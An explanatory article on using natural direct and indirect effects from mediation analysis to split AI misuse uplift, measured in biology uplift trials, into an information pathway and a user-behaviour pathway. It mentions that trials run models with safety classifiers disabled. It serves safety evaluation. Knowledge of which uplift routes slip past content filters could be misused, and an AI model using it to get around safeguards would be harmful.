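# Splitting AI misuse uplift into content and user-behaviour pathways with natural direct and indirect effects

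## Uplift trials and the total effect they measure

In research on AI misuse, uplift is how much access to an AI model increases people's success at a harmful task, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. Uplift trials measure this by giving some participants a model and others only the alternative, then comparing their results on the same task. The task is harmless but requires skills that a harmful project would also need. Developers and governments use these trials when judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Researchers in education, medicine and software use the same design to study benefits.

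An uplift trial estimates an effect by comparing two averages. Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for splitting a treatment's effect according to the routes through which it works. In principle, it could separate the uplift due to the information a model supplies from the uplift due to changes in what its users do.

### Participants, comparison and task

The largest public trial of novices in this area of laboratory biology took place at the research group Active Site between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They then randomly assigned 77 people to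 a group with LLMs and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each participant worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Assessors who did not know which group a participant was in judged each task against a fixed criterion.

Novices represent one kind of threat. To represent another, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons or biodefence expertise, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's account of how it tested a model). Trials cannot recruit actual attackers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the students and professionals who stand in for them have different motives and constraints, so an uplift estimate depends partly on how well the incentives and the framing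 of the task make up for the difference.

Measured uplift depends on what the control group may use as well as who is in it. In the Active Site trial, the control group had search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube and read-only access to discussion forums, while the researchers blocked language models and messaging. The other group had the same resources plus language models, so the trial measured what models add to the internet. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, explains this choice by saying that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. For Mythos Preview, the company instead defined uplift relative to the tools of 2023. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a productivity pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had no group without AI; participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude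 Opus 4.6. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was compared, and figures from trials with different controls are not directly comparable.

The outcome is a proxy because researchers cannot ask volunteers to cause the actual harm. Active Site's participants worked with a modified adeno-associated virus, a type that Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes as non-pathogenic and common in gene therapy. Many trials stop before any laboratory work, at a written plan that experts grade. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot, reserves the term "real uplift" for performance at the bench, as opposed to gains in knowledge. A good plan can still fail in the laboratory. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also warned that a trial that finds no uplift along one route to a harm does not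 rule out uplift along untested routes.

Participants often work with models whose safeguards the developer has disabled, because refusals would hide what the model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, accepts that tests of maximal performance may need such access. Hong and colleagues likewise used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges. The resulting uplift is what a user could gain without safeguards, which developers need to know when deciding how strong to make them.

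### From a result to a decision

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds and ties stronger safeguards to them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these safeguards apply when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 received them for the second reason. A trial can inform such a judgement without deciding it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said in advance that it would consider a virology planning trial notable if participants with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18. The average was 4.3, in a group of only twelve, and the company still applied real-time classifiers to the model because of its wider evidence. Beyond company policy, the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and statutes in New York and California require public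 reporting of safety evaluations.

Trials are hard to fit into this process. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site study, described the difficulties in a February 2026 post for METR. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and a company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and planned deployment. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick automated tests used at each release can be trusted. This only works if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models that it cannot recall. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and trials with teams of experts would be harder still. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them,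 because safeguards take months to develop.

### One participant, two possible results

Suppose Ana takes part in an uplift trial. Let A = 1 if she has access to the model and A = 0 if she has only the internet. Let Y = 1 if she completes the task and Y = 0 if she does not. Before group assignment, Ana has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the value Y would take if she had the model, and Y(0) is the value it would take if she had only the internet. Her uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if she would succeed only with the model, 0 if the model would not change her outcome, and −1 if she would succeed only without it.

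Nobody can observe that difference, because Ana does the task for the first time only once. Researchers sometimes ask participants how they would have done without the model. In an exercise on crop disease with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar figures from the system card of a successor model, where 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Such answers are guesses at Y(0) from people who have experienced only Y(1), and someone who has relied on a model for two days may be a poor judge of what they would have managed alone.

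A trial gives up on the individual and estimates the average. The total effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E means the average over the people in the study. Random assignment makes both terms on the right estimable. Because a coin toss pays no attention to anyone's ability or motivation, A is independent of the pair Y(1), Y(0), and the people who receive the model are, apart from chance, like the people who do not. In symbols,

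E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)].

The first equality holds because the outcome we observe for someone with the model is that person's Y(1), and the second holds because of randomisation. The same argument gives E[Y(0)] from the control group, so the difference between the two group averages estimates the total effect. If people had chosen whether to use a model, the keener or more technical ones might have chosen it more often, and the comparison would have mixed the effects of their keenness or skill with the effect of the model.

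Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 would succeed with or without the model, 20 only with it, 5 only without it, and 45 in neither case. Then 50% would succeed with access and 35% without, a total effect of 15 percentage points. A trial can estimate this effect but cannot distinguish this population from one in which the model helps 15 people succeed and causes no one to fail, because both produce the same two success rates.

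The argument also requires that one person's result not depend on which group another person is in, and that "access to the model" mean the same thing for everyone who has it. Access also differs from use. People given a model are free to ignore it, and four of the 76 participants in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools. Comparing the assigned groups therefore measures the effect of being offered the model under those conditions, however much people then use it.

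### Why the same total can mean different things

Suppose a participant makes n attempts at a task, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for a control group and for three invented ways a model might change p or n.

| Case | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Eventual success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
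| Internet only | 20% | 2 | 36% | – |
| Model improves the information | 36% | 2 | 59% | 23 points |
| Model leads users to try more often | 20% | 4 | 59% | 23 points |
| Better information, but users give up sooner | 36% | 1 | 36% | 0 |

A trial that records only final success cannot distinguish better information from greater persistence, since both give an uplift of 23 points. A total effect of zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. In the last row, the model made each attempt much more likely to succeed, but users cancelled the gain by stopping early. There is randomised evidence that access to AI can change how long people keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems and then removed it without warning. Those participants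 skipped 20% of the next three problems, against 11% in the control group. The size of this effect tells us little about misuse, because the tasks were school mathematics and the drop in persistence came after the AI was removed.

Besides making people more persistent, access to a model might lead them to start a task more readily or search for information differently. Hong and colleagues observed that participants with models began more of the tasks and ran fewer internet searches. The difference in tasks begun is hard to interpret, since the model may have encouraged people to start or given them a fact that anyone would need to start.

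In the METR post, Righetti argues that a trial like Active Site's measures a model's maximum capability together with the participants' ability to use it. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them diagnose a failed experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports this argument with evidence from computer-based tasks, where models alone often outperformed the novices using them. If people are slow to learn what a model can do, a trial today will understate the uplift available to more practised users later.

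A model's capability and a user's ability to use it do not correspond exactly to information and behaviour, though, because a skilled user asks better questions and so receives better information. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice and handled poor prompts badly. Other commentators had attributed the low total effect only to the participants' lack of hands-on skill, but it may partly reflect the models' mistakes, since the total is consistent with both explanations.

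The difference matters because the two kinds of uplift need different safeguards. A developer can address uplift that comes mainly from information by withholding that information, as blocking classifiers do. But if uplift comes mainly from users starting sooner and keeping going because a model plans their work and talks them through setbacks, a filter on dangerous facts would leave much of it in place, and the developer would have to limit the coaching.

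### Difficulties that practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, out of 53 they had approached. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and seven dealt at least in part with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect work at universities and independent institutes. Three of the difficulties the interviewees raised become more serious when the total effect has to be split into pathways.

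People differ widely in their skill with AI. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete beginner, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Randomisation balances skill between the groups on average, so differences in skill do not bias the total effect for the people studied, though the result may not carry over to others. Users' behaviour, however, is not assigned at random. Skilled users may well persist longer and also succeed more often for reasons unrelated to persistence, so a comparison of persistent with less persistent users would attribute some of the effect of skill to persistence. Researchers can measure skill at recruitment, balance the groups on it or train everyone beforehand, as Active Site did, but its four hours of training probably left differences in skill among the 153 participants.

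Models can also change during a study. One expert, planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a nominally unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, Y(1) no longer has a single meaning. If everyone switches at the same time, the comparison is still valid, but it measures the effect of access to a changing system. An update can alter both pathways at once, because a refusal withholds information and may also lead the user to look elsewhere. The experts mainly recommend that developers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

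Finally, participants know whether they have a model. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who gets the treatment, but people who talk to an AI system for eight weeks will notice. Those who expect help may try harder, or may relax. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether to treat this effect as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI, and either choice is defensible when measuring the total effect. The choice matters more when dividing the total, because extra attempts that result from a participant's expectations would count as a change in behaviour even if the model's answers were useless.

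Randomly assigning access to the model identifies the total effect, but participants still choose how they behave. With a record of what each participant did and assumptions about why they did it, mediation analysis might be able to divide the total effect into a content pathway and a behaviour pathway. The content pathway is the uplift that would remain if users behaved as they would have without the model. The behaviour pathway is the uplift that comes from the change in what they do.

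## Natural direct and indirect effects, defined and worked through

Statisticians have exact definitions for the two pathways, called the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. An indirect effect is the part of a treatment's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and a direct effect is the rest. In an uplift trial, the treatment is access to the model, and the mediator, written M, is a measured behaviour, such as whether a participant keeps attempting the task.

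Social scientists long estimated both effects with linear equations, in which the indirect effect is the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. This method works only if the mediator has the same effect on the outcome with the treatment as without it. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, used potential outcomes instead. They also showed that a trial that randomises only the treatment cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every participant goes through both conditions. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recalls that researchers then neglected these effects for nine years. Interest revived after Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave assumptions under which the effects could be estimated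 from data and examples of decisions that depend on these effects.

### Having the model but behaving as if without it

Suppose that Ana, the participant in the earlier example, would give up early with only the internet but keep going with the model. Now imagine that she has the model and can ask it anything, yet gives up as early as she would have without it. Her result in that situation shows how much the model helps her when it doesn't change her persistence.

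Let M(1) be her behaviour with access and M(0) her behaviour without it, where 1 means that she keeps attempting the task and 0 that she gives up. Let Y(a, m) be her result when access is set to a and her behaviour to m. Her result in the imagined situation is Y(1, M(0)). This is a nested counterfactual, because one potential outcome, M(0), is an input to another. For Ana, M(0) = 0, so Y(1, M(0)) is Y(1, 0), the result of having the model and giving up. A second participant, Ben, would persist in either group, so his M(0) is 1 and his Y(1, M(0)) is the result he gets when he has the model.

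Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) for someone like Ana, because she persists if she has the model, and if she does not have it, the trial shows only her outcome without it. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, says the quantity combines parallel worlds, and that a strict follower of Karl Popper would call its study metaphysics because no experiment could refute a claim about it. The ordinary potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are easier to defend, because a trial shows each of them for one of its groups, while no group shows Y(1, M(0)) for all its members. The trial does reveal it for some participants, like Ben, but we cannot tell from the trial who they are.

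Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, look for conditions under which Y(1, M(0)) can be defined within a single world. Suppose a trait fixed before the trial determined whether a person would persist without the model. Then Y(1, M(0)) would be the outcome of giving that person the model and setting their persistence to the level the trait determines. For a binary mediator, however, the paper's conditions for replacing M(0) in this way imply that the treatment can remove the mediator but never cause it. This does not fit a model that gets people to persist when they would otherwise have given up.

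### The two effects and why they sum to the total

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the average effect of access when each person's behaviour stays as it would be without access:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the average effect of the change in behaviour when everyone has access:

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))].

When we add them, Y(1, M(0)) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

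NDE + NIE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

which is the total effect. The last step assumes that Y(1, M(1)) equals Y(1) and that Y(0, M(0)) equals Y(0). In words, setting a person's behaviour to what it would have been anyway does not change their result. Ding calls this the composition assumption and points out that nobody can prove it, although one can avoid the difficulty by defining Y(1) as Y(1, M(1)) in the first place.

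The NDE covers every route from access to success that does not run through M. If M records only persistence, and access also leads people to start sooner or search differently, the benefit of those changes counts as direct. The NDE therefore isolates the content pathway only to the extent that M captures how access changes behaviour.

### An invented example

In an invented trial, M = 1 if a participant keeps attempting the task and M = 0 if they give up. Without access, 40% of participants keep attempting it, compared with 70% with access. The table gives their success rates.

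| | Gives up (M = 0) | Keeps attempting (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 5% | 30% |
| Access | 10% | 50% |

We assume for now that these rates are causal, meaning that making people persist or give up would produce the corresponding rate in the table, whatever they would have done if left alone.

The average of Y(1, M(0)) weights the success rates of people with access by how often people without access give up or persist. Without access, 60% give up and 40% persist, so the average is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.26. The same method gives the averages for all four combinations.

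| Quantity | Success rates | Persistence | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | No access | No access | 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | Access | No access | 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Y(0, M(1)) | No access | Access | 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Y(1, M(1)) | Access | Access | 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.50 | 0.38 |

The total effect is 0.38 − 0.15 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points. The NDE is 0.26 − 0.15 = 0.11 and the NIE is 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12. Access would have raised success by 11 points if it had not changed persistence, and the change in persistence adds another 12.

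Multiplying two effects gives the same NIE. Access raises the share of people who persist by 30 percentage points, and among people with access, persisting raises the success rate by 40 points, from 10% to 50%, so the NIE is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Ding derives this formula for any mediator with two values, under assumptions like the one made here.

### Fixing everyone's behaviour at one value

The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the effect of access when everyone's mediator takes the same chosen value m:

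CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

The controlled direct effect (CDE) has no nested term, and an experiment that randomised both access and behaviour could estimate it. The invented trial has two. If everyone gave up, access would raise success from 5% to 10%, so CDE(0) is 5 percentage points. If everyone persisted, access would raise success from 30% to 50%, so CDE(1) is 20 points. The NDE is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of people who give up (60%) and persist (40%) without access: 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 points.

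Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it is measured at the amount of aspirin the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. The same would hold for Ana if the model's information helped only people who persist. Her natural direct effect would be zero, although access would help her if something else made her persist with or without it.

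A controlled direct effect has no matching indirect effect. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the route through behaviour, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct route and leave the other open. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total does not solve the problem either. Suppose that access in the invented trial did not change persistence, so that 40% of people persisted in both groups. The total effect would then be 11 points, none of it due to a change in behaviour. Subtracting CDE(0) would still leave 6 points, but these come from the model being more useful to the 40% who persist anyway, so they are not an indirect effect.

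### The other order, and interaction

The calculation so far gave people the model first and then changed their behaviour. We can also change behaviour first, using Y(0, M(1)), the result for a person who has no model but persists as they would with one. The indirect effect is then 0.225 − 0.15 = 0.075 and the direct effect is 0.38 − 0.225 = 0.155, which again add up to 0.23. Behaviour accounts for 52% of the uplift in the original order and 33% in this one, even though the participants, the model and the results are the same.

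The two indirect effects differ by 0.045 because of interaction, which means that the effect of access depends on the level of the mediator. In this example, information adds 20 points for people who persist and 5 for those who give up, perhaps because people who keep trying have more chances to use it. The interaction is the 15-point difference between these gains. Access raises the share of people who persist by 30 points, so the interaction contributes 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. These 4.5 points require both the information and the added persistence. They are counted under behaviour in the original order and under content in the reverse order.

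The size and even the sign of an interaction depend on the scale. Persisting raises the success rate by 25 percentage points without the model and by 40 with it, but it multiplies the rate by six without the model and by five with it. The split above is in percentage points, the natural scale when the concern is how many more people would succeed.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins can do anything alone, so the whole effect is interaction. We attribute all of it to the proteins if we give the drug first, and none of it if we activate the proteins first.

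The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a three-way decomposition that reports the interaction separately and so makes it unnecessary to choose an order. In the invented trial it looks like this:

| Component | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect with behaviour as it would be without access | 0.110 | 48% |
| Indirect effect with no access to the model | 0.075 | 33% |
| Mediated interaction | 0.045 | 20% |
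| Total | 0.230 | 100% |

(The shares add to 101% because of rounding.) In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that the third component can carry clinical information, so researchers are wrong to treat it as a statistical nuisance. In an uplift trial, it would measure how much the model's information and the persistence it produces reinforce each other. A four-way version also splits the direct effect of 0.110 into the 0.05 that access would add if everyone gave up and the 0.06 that arises because some people persist even without access.

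Papers use the same names for different quantities, so it helps to check which order a paper follows. Nabi and Benkeser label a component "total" if it includes the mediated interaction and "pure" if it does not. The NDE and NIE defined above are the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect. Pearl uses the same NDE but defines the NIE with the treatment absent, which makes it 0.075 here. Pearl's two effects therefore sum to 0.185, which is less than the total effect. The total effect equals the NDE minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from access to no access. That indirect effect is 0.26 − 0.38 = −0.12, so the total effect is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23.

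In the 2014 article, Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the NDE. That remainder does not describe the same change, from no treatment to treatment, as the NDE, which makes the two hard to compare. Pearl still gives both versions of the indirect effect a meaning. In the invented trial, 12 points of uplift would be lost if persistence could not respond to access, and Pearl calls this the effect "owed to" mediation. A change in persistence alone would produce only 7.5 points, which is the effect "explained by" mediation.

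For uplift, a good practical reason to start from Y(1, M(0)) is that someone who has a model and gives up early is easier to picture than someone who has no model and persists as though one were helping. This choice counts the whole interaction as part of the behaviour pathway, so a study that reports a large behaviour pathway should also report how much of it is interaction.

### When a "proportion mediated" misleads

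Researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total effect and call the result the proportion mediated. In the invented trial, it is 52% or 33%, depending on the order, and the average is 42%. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) includes averaging the two orders among the valid decompositions. The average divides the interaction equally between the pathways, but nothing in the data supports an equal division.

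The ratio also falls outside the range of 0 to 100% when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In an earlier example, users with better information gave up sooner. Suppose the model raises the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 38%, but users with the model make one attempt instead of two. Success rises from 36% to 38%, a total effect of 2 points. With two attempts, users with the model would have reached 61.6%, so the direct effect is 25.6 points, the indirect effect is −23.6 points, and the proportion mediated is about −1,180%.

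Real data can produce equally strange ratios. Chetty and Imai discuss a study of Taiwanese families that examined whether having a second-born brother affected an eldest daughter's chance of entering university. A brother may take resources away from her, but parents who have a son may stop at fewer children, which leaves more for each child. A standard analysis put the total effect at 0.20 percentage points and the effect through family size at 0.22, a proportion of 110%. Another analysis used twin births as a source of chance variation in family size. It found almost the same total, 0.21 points, but an indirect effect of 2.24 and a direct effect of −2.03, so the proportion mediated exceeded 1,000%. The total was too small to distinguish from zero, which makes any ratio with it as the denominator unstable. The proportion would also be unstable in an uplift trial with a low total effect,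 such as Active Site's. In teaching slides on mediation, Shellenberger (2024) advises against using the proportion by itself as evidence for or against mediation.

Interaction can reverse the sign of an indirect effect as well as change its size. Ding's numerical example, the "mediator paradox", adapts easily to uplift. Suppose that access increases persistence by one unit, and that each unit of persistence adds 1 to a person's score without the model but subtracts 0.5 with it. This might happen if people with the model kept following bad advice while the others moved on to better sources. In a trial with two groups of equal size, each unit of persistence would add 0.25 to the score on average. The NIE would still be −0.5, because access increases persistence among people who have the model, and persistence lowers their scores. Under Pearl's definition, which holds the treatment absent, the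 indirect effect would be +1. A trial that reported only the average effects of access on persistence and of persistence on the score would show two positive effects and would not reveal the negative NIE.

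## Which user behaviours can serve as the mediator

How large the direct and indirect effects are depends on which behaviour researchers choose as M. In the invented trial, M was persistence, and access had a natural direct effect of 11 points. If the researchers had instead recorded how often people checked what they read, the direct effect would probably have been different, even with the same participants and results. The direct effect includes every effect of access that doesn't pass through M, so it represents the content pathway only if M covers every change in behaviour that affects success.

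The same problem arises in psychotherapy research. *Understanding the effects of a complex psychological intervention on symptoms of depression* examines several mediators together in a therapy trial in Goa, India. One is behavioural activation, in which patients resume rewarding activities. The estimate for behavioural activation could have been too high or too low without an adjustment for the characteristics of the therapy sessions.

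Researchers who measure several behaviours sometimes estimate the share of the effect that runs through each one and add up the shares. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, explains that this fails if the mediators affect one another or interact. For example, users must start a task before they can persist at it, so success that comes from doing both would count towards both shares. Estimating the effect through all the behaviours together is safer, and researchers can do it without knowing which behaviour affects which.

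Even if the mediator covered every relevant behaviour, the behaviour pathway could still include effects that begin with information. Suppose a model tells Ana that a step often fails and is worth retrying, and she tries again and succeeds. Her success counts under behaviour because it came through her persistence, even though information prompted her to persist. A filter that blocked this information would also remove this part of the behaviour pathway.

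### Errors in recording behaviour

Suppose the invented trial misrecords persistence for a random one in ten participants, regardless of their group or whether they persisted. Recorded persistence then rises from 42% without access to 66% with it, a difference of 24 points, when the true difference is 30. Among people with access, recorded persisters succeed 48% of the time and the others 18%, a gap of 30 points, when the true gap is 40. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.072 instead of the true 0.12. The total effect does not change, so the direct effect is overestimated by 4.8 points.

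| Record of persistence | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 11.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Wrong for one in ten people in both groups | 15.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Misses a quarter of persisters in the internet group only | 7.0 points | 16.0 points |

VanderWeele explains that random error in measuring the mediator weakens its association with the outcome, and so shrinks the estimated indirect effect. This always happens when the mediator has two values, and usually when it has more, such as a count of attempts. The estimated direct effect grows correspondingly. Careless measurement of behaviour therefore tends to attribute too much of the uplift to content, and a developer who relied on the result would overestimate how much a filter would reduce uplift.

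The last row of the table shows the opposite bias, which is a real danger in uplift trials because the two groups leave different records. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that uplift studies produce unusually rich interaction logs, but the internet group has no model conversations to log. If researchers have to infer that group's persistence from browser histories, they may miss people who kept working at the bench. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, note that such errors can bias direct effects in unintuitive ways. Their corrections use a variable related to the recording errors and do not need a perfect record for anyone, as long as the record is better than chance. It would be simpler to record persistence the same way for everyone, for example from laboratory notebooks.

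Even with complete transcripts, someone has to decide how to classify each message. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the messages people sent to an AI assistant while playing board games. The researchers compared the labels with a person's on 150 messages, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.94 for direct requests for a solution but only 0.62 for thinking aloud. The thinking-aloud label also included messages that named a move and asked whether it was good, which were much more likely to get a direct answer than other messages with that label.

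### Testing the candidates

A usable mediator must meet three conditions. The behaviour must exist in both groups, because M(0) is its value without access. It must come before the outcome. It must also be possible, at least in principle, to change the behaviour by itself, since Y(1, M(0)) combines access with the behaviour that would occur without it. In *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) stress that statistical analysis generally cannot establish whether a variable is a mediator, so researchers have to specify its role in advance from what they know about the subject.

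| Behaviour | Exists without the model? | Comes before the outcome? | Can change by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence, number of attempts | Yes | Only if measured early | Yes |
| Using other sources | Yes | If measured early | Partly |
| Checking advice | For advice from other sources | If measured early | Yes |
| Following advice | For advice from other sources | If measured early | Hardly |
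| Prompting the model | No | If measured early | Only with access |

**Starting the task** is easy to record, and researchers could change it alone by telling everyone to begin on a certain day. But if it is the mediator, the indirect effect includes some of the help the model gives after people start. Suppose that half of the participants would start without the model and 80% with it, and that 20% of starters succeed without the model and 40% with it. If these rates are causal, the total effect is 32% − 10% = 22 points. The direct effect is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 points, and the indirect effect is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 points. If the additional starters had no help from the model after they began, they would add only 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 points. The other 6 points come from the model's help after they start.

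**Persistence** looks like the most natural mediator, but counting attempts measures it poorly because people stop when they succeed. Suppose all participants are willing to make up to four attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, they make 3.0 attempts on average. If a model raises the chance to 50%, they make 1.9. They are just as willing to continue, but the lower count makes it look as if the model led them to give up sooner. Researchers could avoid this by measuring effort in an early period, before anyone could have finished. The direct effect would then include any effect of the model on later persistence that early effort did not capture.

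**Use of other sources** also occurs in both groups, and Hong and colleagues found that participants with models ran fewer searches. Researchers could require a minimum number of searches, but this would also change how much time participants have for the rest of the task. A search that repeats what a model has already explained is less useful than the same search by someone without a model. Searches also supply information, so an indirect effect through searching would partly be an effect of content from a different source.

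**Checking advice** is a plausible mediator because it can occur in both groups, provided researchers define it to cover advice from any source. People in the internet group, for example, can compare a forum post with another web page. Researchers could also change the behaviour with training or reminders. They have to choose between measuring the number of checks, which rises with the amount of advice a person receives, and the share of advice checked, which is undefined for someone who received none.

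**Following advice** is much harder to transfer from one group to the other. With only the internet, Ana might follow a web page's instructions, but the model might give her quite different ones, and following those would be a different action. The value of following advice also depends on how good the advice is. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong advice, so a measure of how readily people followed it would combine actions that helped them with actions that set them back.

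### Why prompting fails

**Prompting** cannot usefully serve as the mediator, even though it is the behaviour most closely tied to the model and the easiest to log. The internet group has no model to prompt, so M(0) is zero for everyone. Y(1, M(0)) is then the result for a person who has the model and never uses it. Apart from any effect of knowing that the model is there, this person is in the same position as someone without access. The direct effect is therefore close to zero and the indirect effect close to the total, whatever the model outputs and however people use it, so a report that prompting explained all of the uplift would be true by construction.

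A controlled direct effect does not help, because Y(0, m) for any positive amount of prompting would require people without the model to prompt it. Excluding people who never prompt does not help either, because in an uplift trial that would exclude the whole internet group. Li and colleagues applied this rule in the first of their two studies, where they excluded 26 of the 165 people who finished because they had never written to the assistant, which left the measures of conversation undefined for them.

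Psychotherapy trials have this structure too. Ginestet, Emsley and Landau (2017), in *Dose–response modeling in mental health using stein‐like estimators with instrumental variables*, re-analysed a trial that assigned 104 people with early schizophrenia to psychological therapy on top of usual care and 103 to usual care alone. People in the second group could not attend therapy, so their number of sessions was zero by design and the quality of their relationship with a therapist was undefined. The researchers called both variables process variables rather than mediators, and estimated how the effect of therapy varied with the number of sessions people would attend if offered it. *Evaluation and validation of social and psychological markers in randomised trials* (2015), a British methods report, likewise uses separate approaches for mediators and process variables.

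For uplift, the corresponding question is whether access helps people more if they would prompt more. Ginestet and colleagues assume that offering therapy has no average effect on people who would attend no sessions. In an uplift trial, this would mean assuming that access to a model has no average effect on people who would not use it. A mediation analysis of prompting would produce this as a near-zero direct effect, but it is better to state it as an assumption than to present it as a finding.

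Prompting skill cannot serve as the mediator, because people have it before they get access. Li and colleagues gave volunteers a prompt-writing test before the games began. In an uplift trial, such a test would show whether skilled users gain more from a model, but it would not split the total uplift into pathways.

### The conversational loop

A participant writes a prompt, the model answers, the participant acts on the answer, and the result leads to a new prompt. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) represents this as a sequence of encounters, each of which can change the person who begins the next. Behaviour here also produces content, because what people learn from a model depends on what they ask it.

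The second study by Li and colleagues shows this especially well because the researchers kept the quality of the solutions fixed. Their 111 participants played the end of a game of Othello with an assistant that had been given the best next move. How it helped still depended on how people wrote. When a message asked directly for a solution, the odds that the assistant named the best move were about 13 times as high. When people thought aloud, the odds of a direct answer fell by more than half, and the assistant more often replied with a guiding question.

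The researchers also tested whether these associations were causal. They rewrote real messages while keeping the core content, earlier conversation, board and assistant the same. In all four models they tried, the replies changed as expected from the associations. In one participant's conversation, the player explained why they thought a planned move was safe, the assistant pointed out the error, and the player realised that diagonals count. Someone who had only asked for a move would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

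The loop between answers and persistence affects what Y(1, M(0)) means. If Ana has the model but gives up as early as she would have without it, she misses the answers to questions she would have asked later. The natural indirect effect therefore includes the benefit of those answers. A filter could block some of them, so a large behaviour pathway is weaker evidence against filters than it seems. An early answer can also affect both later persistence and success, so it is a confounder caused by access.

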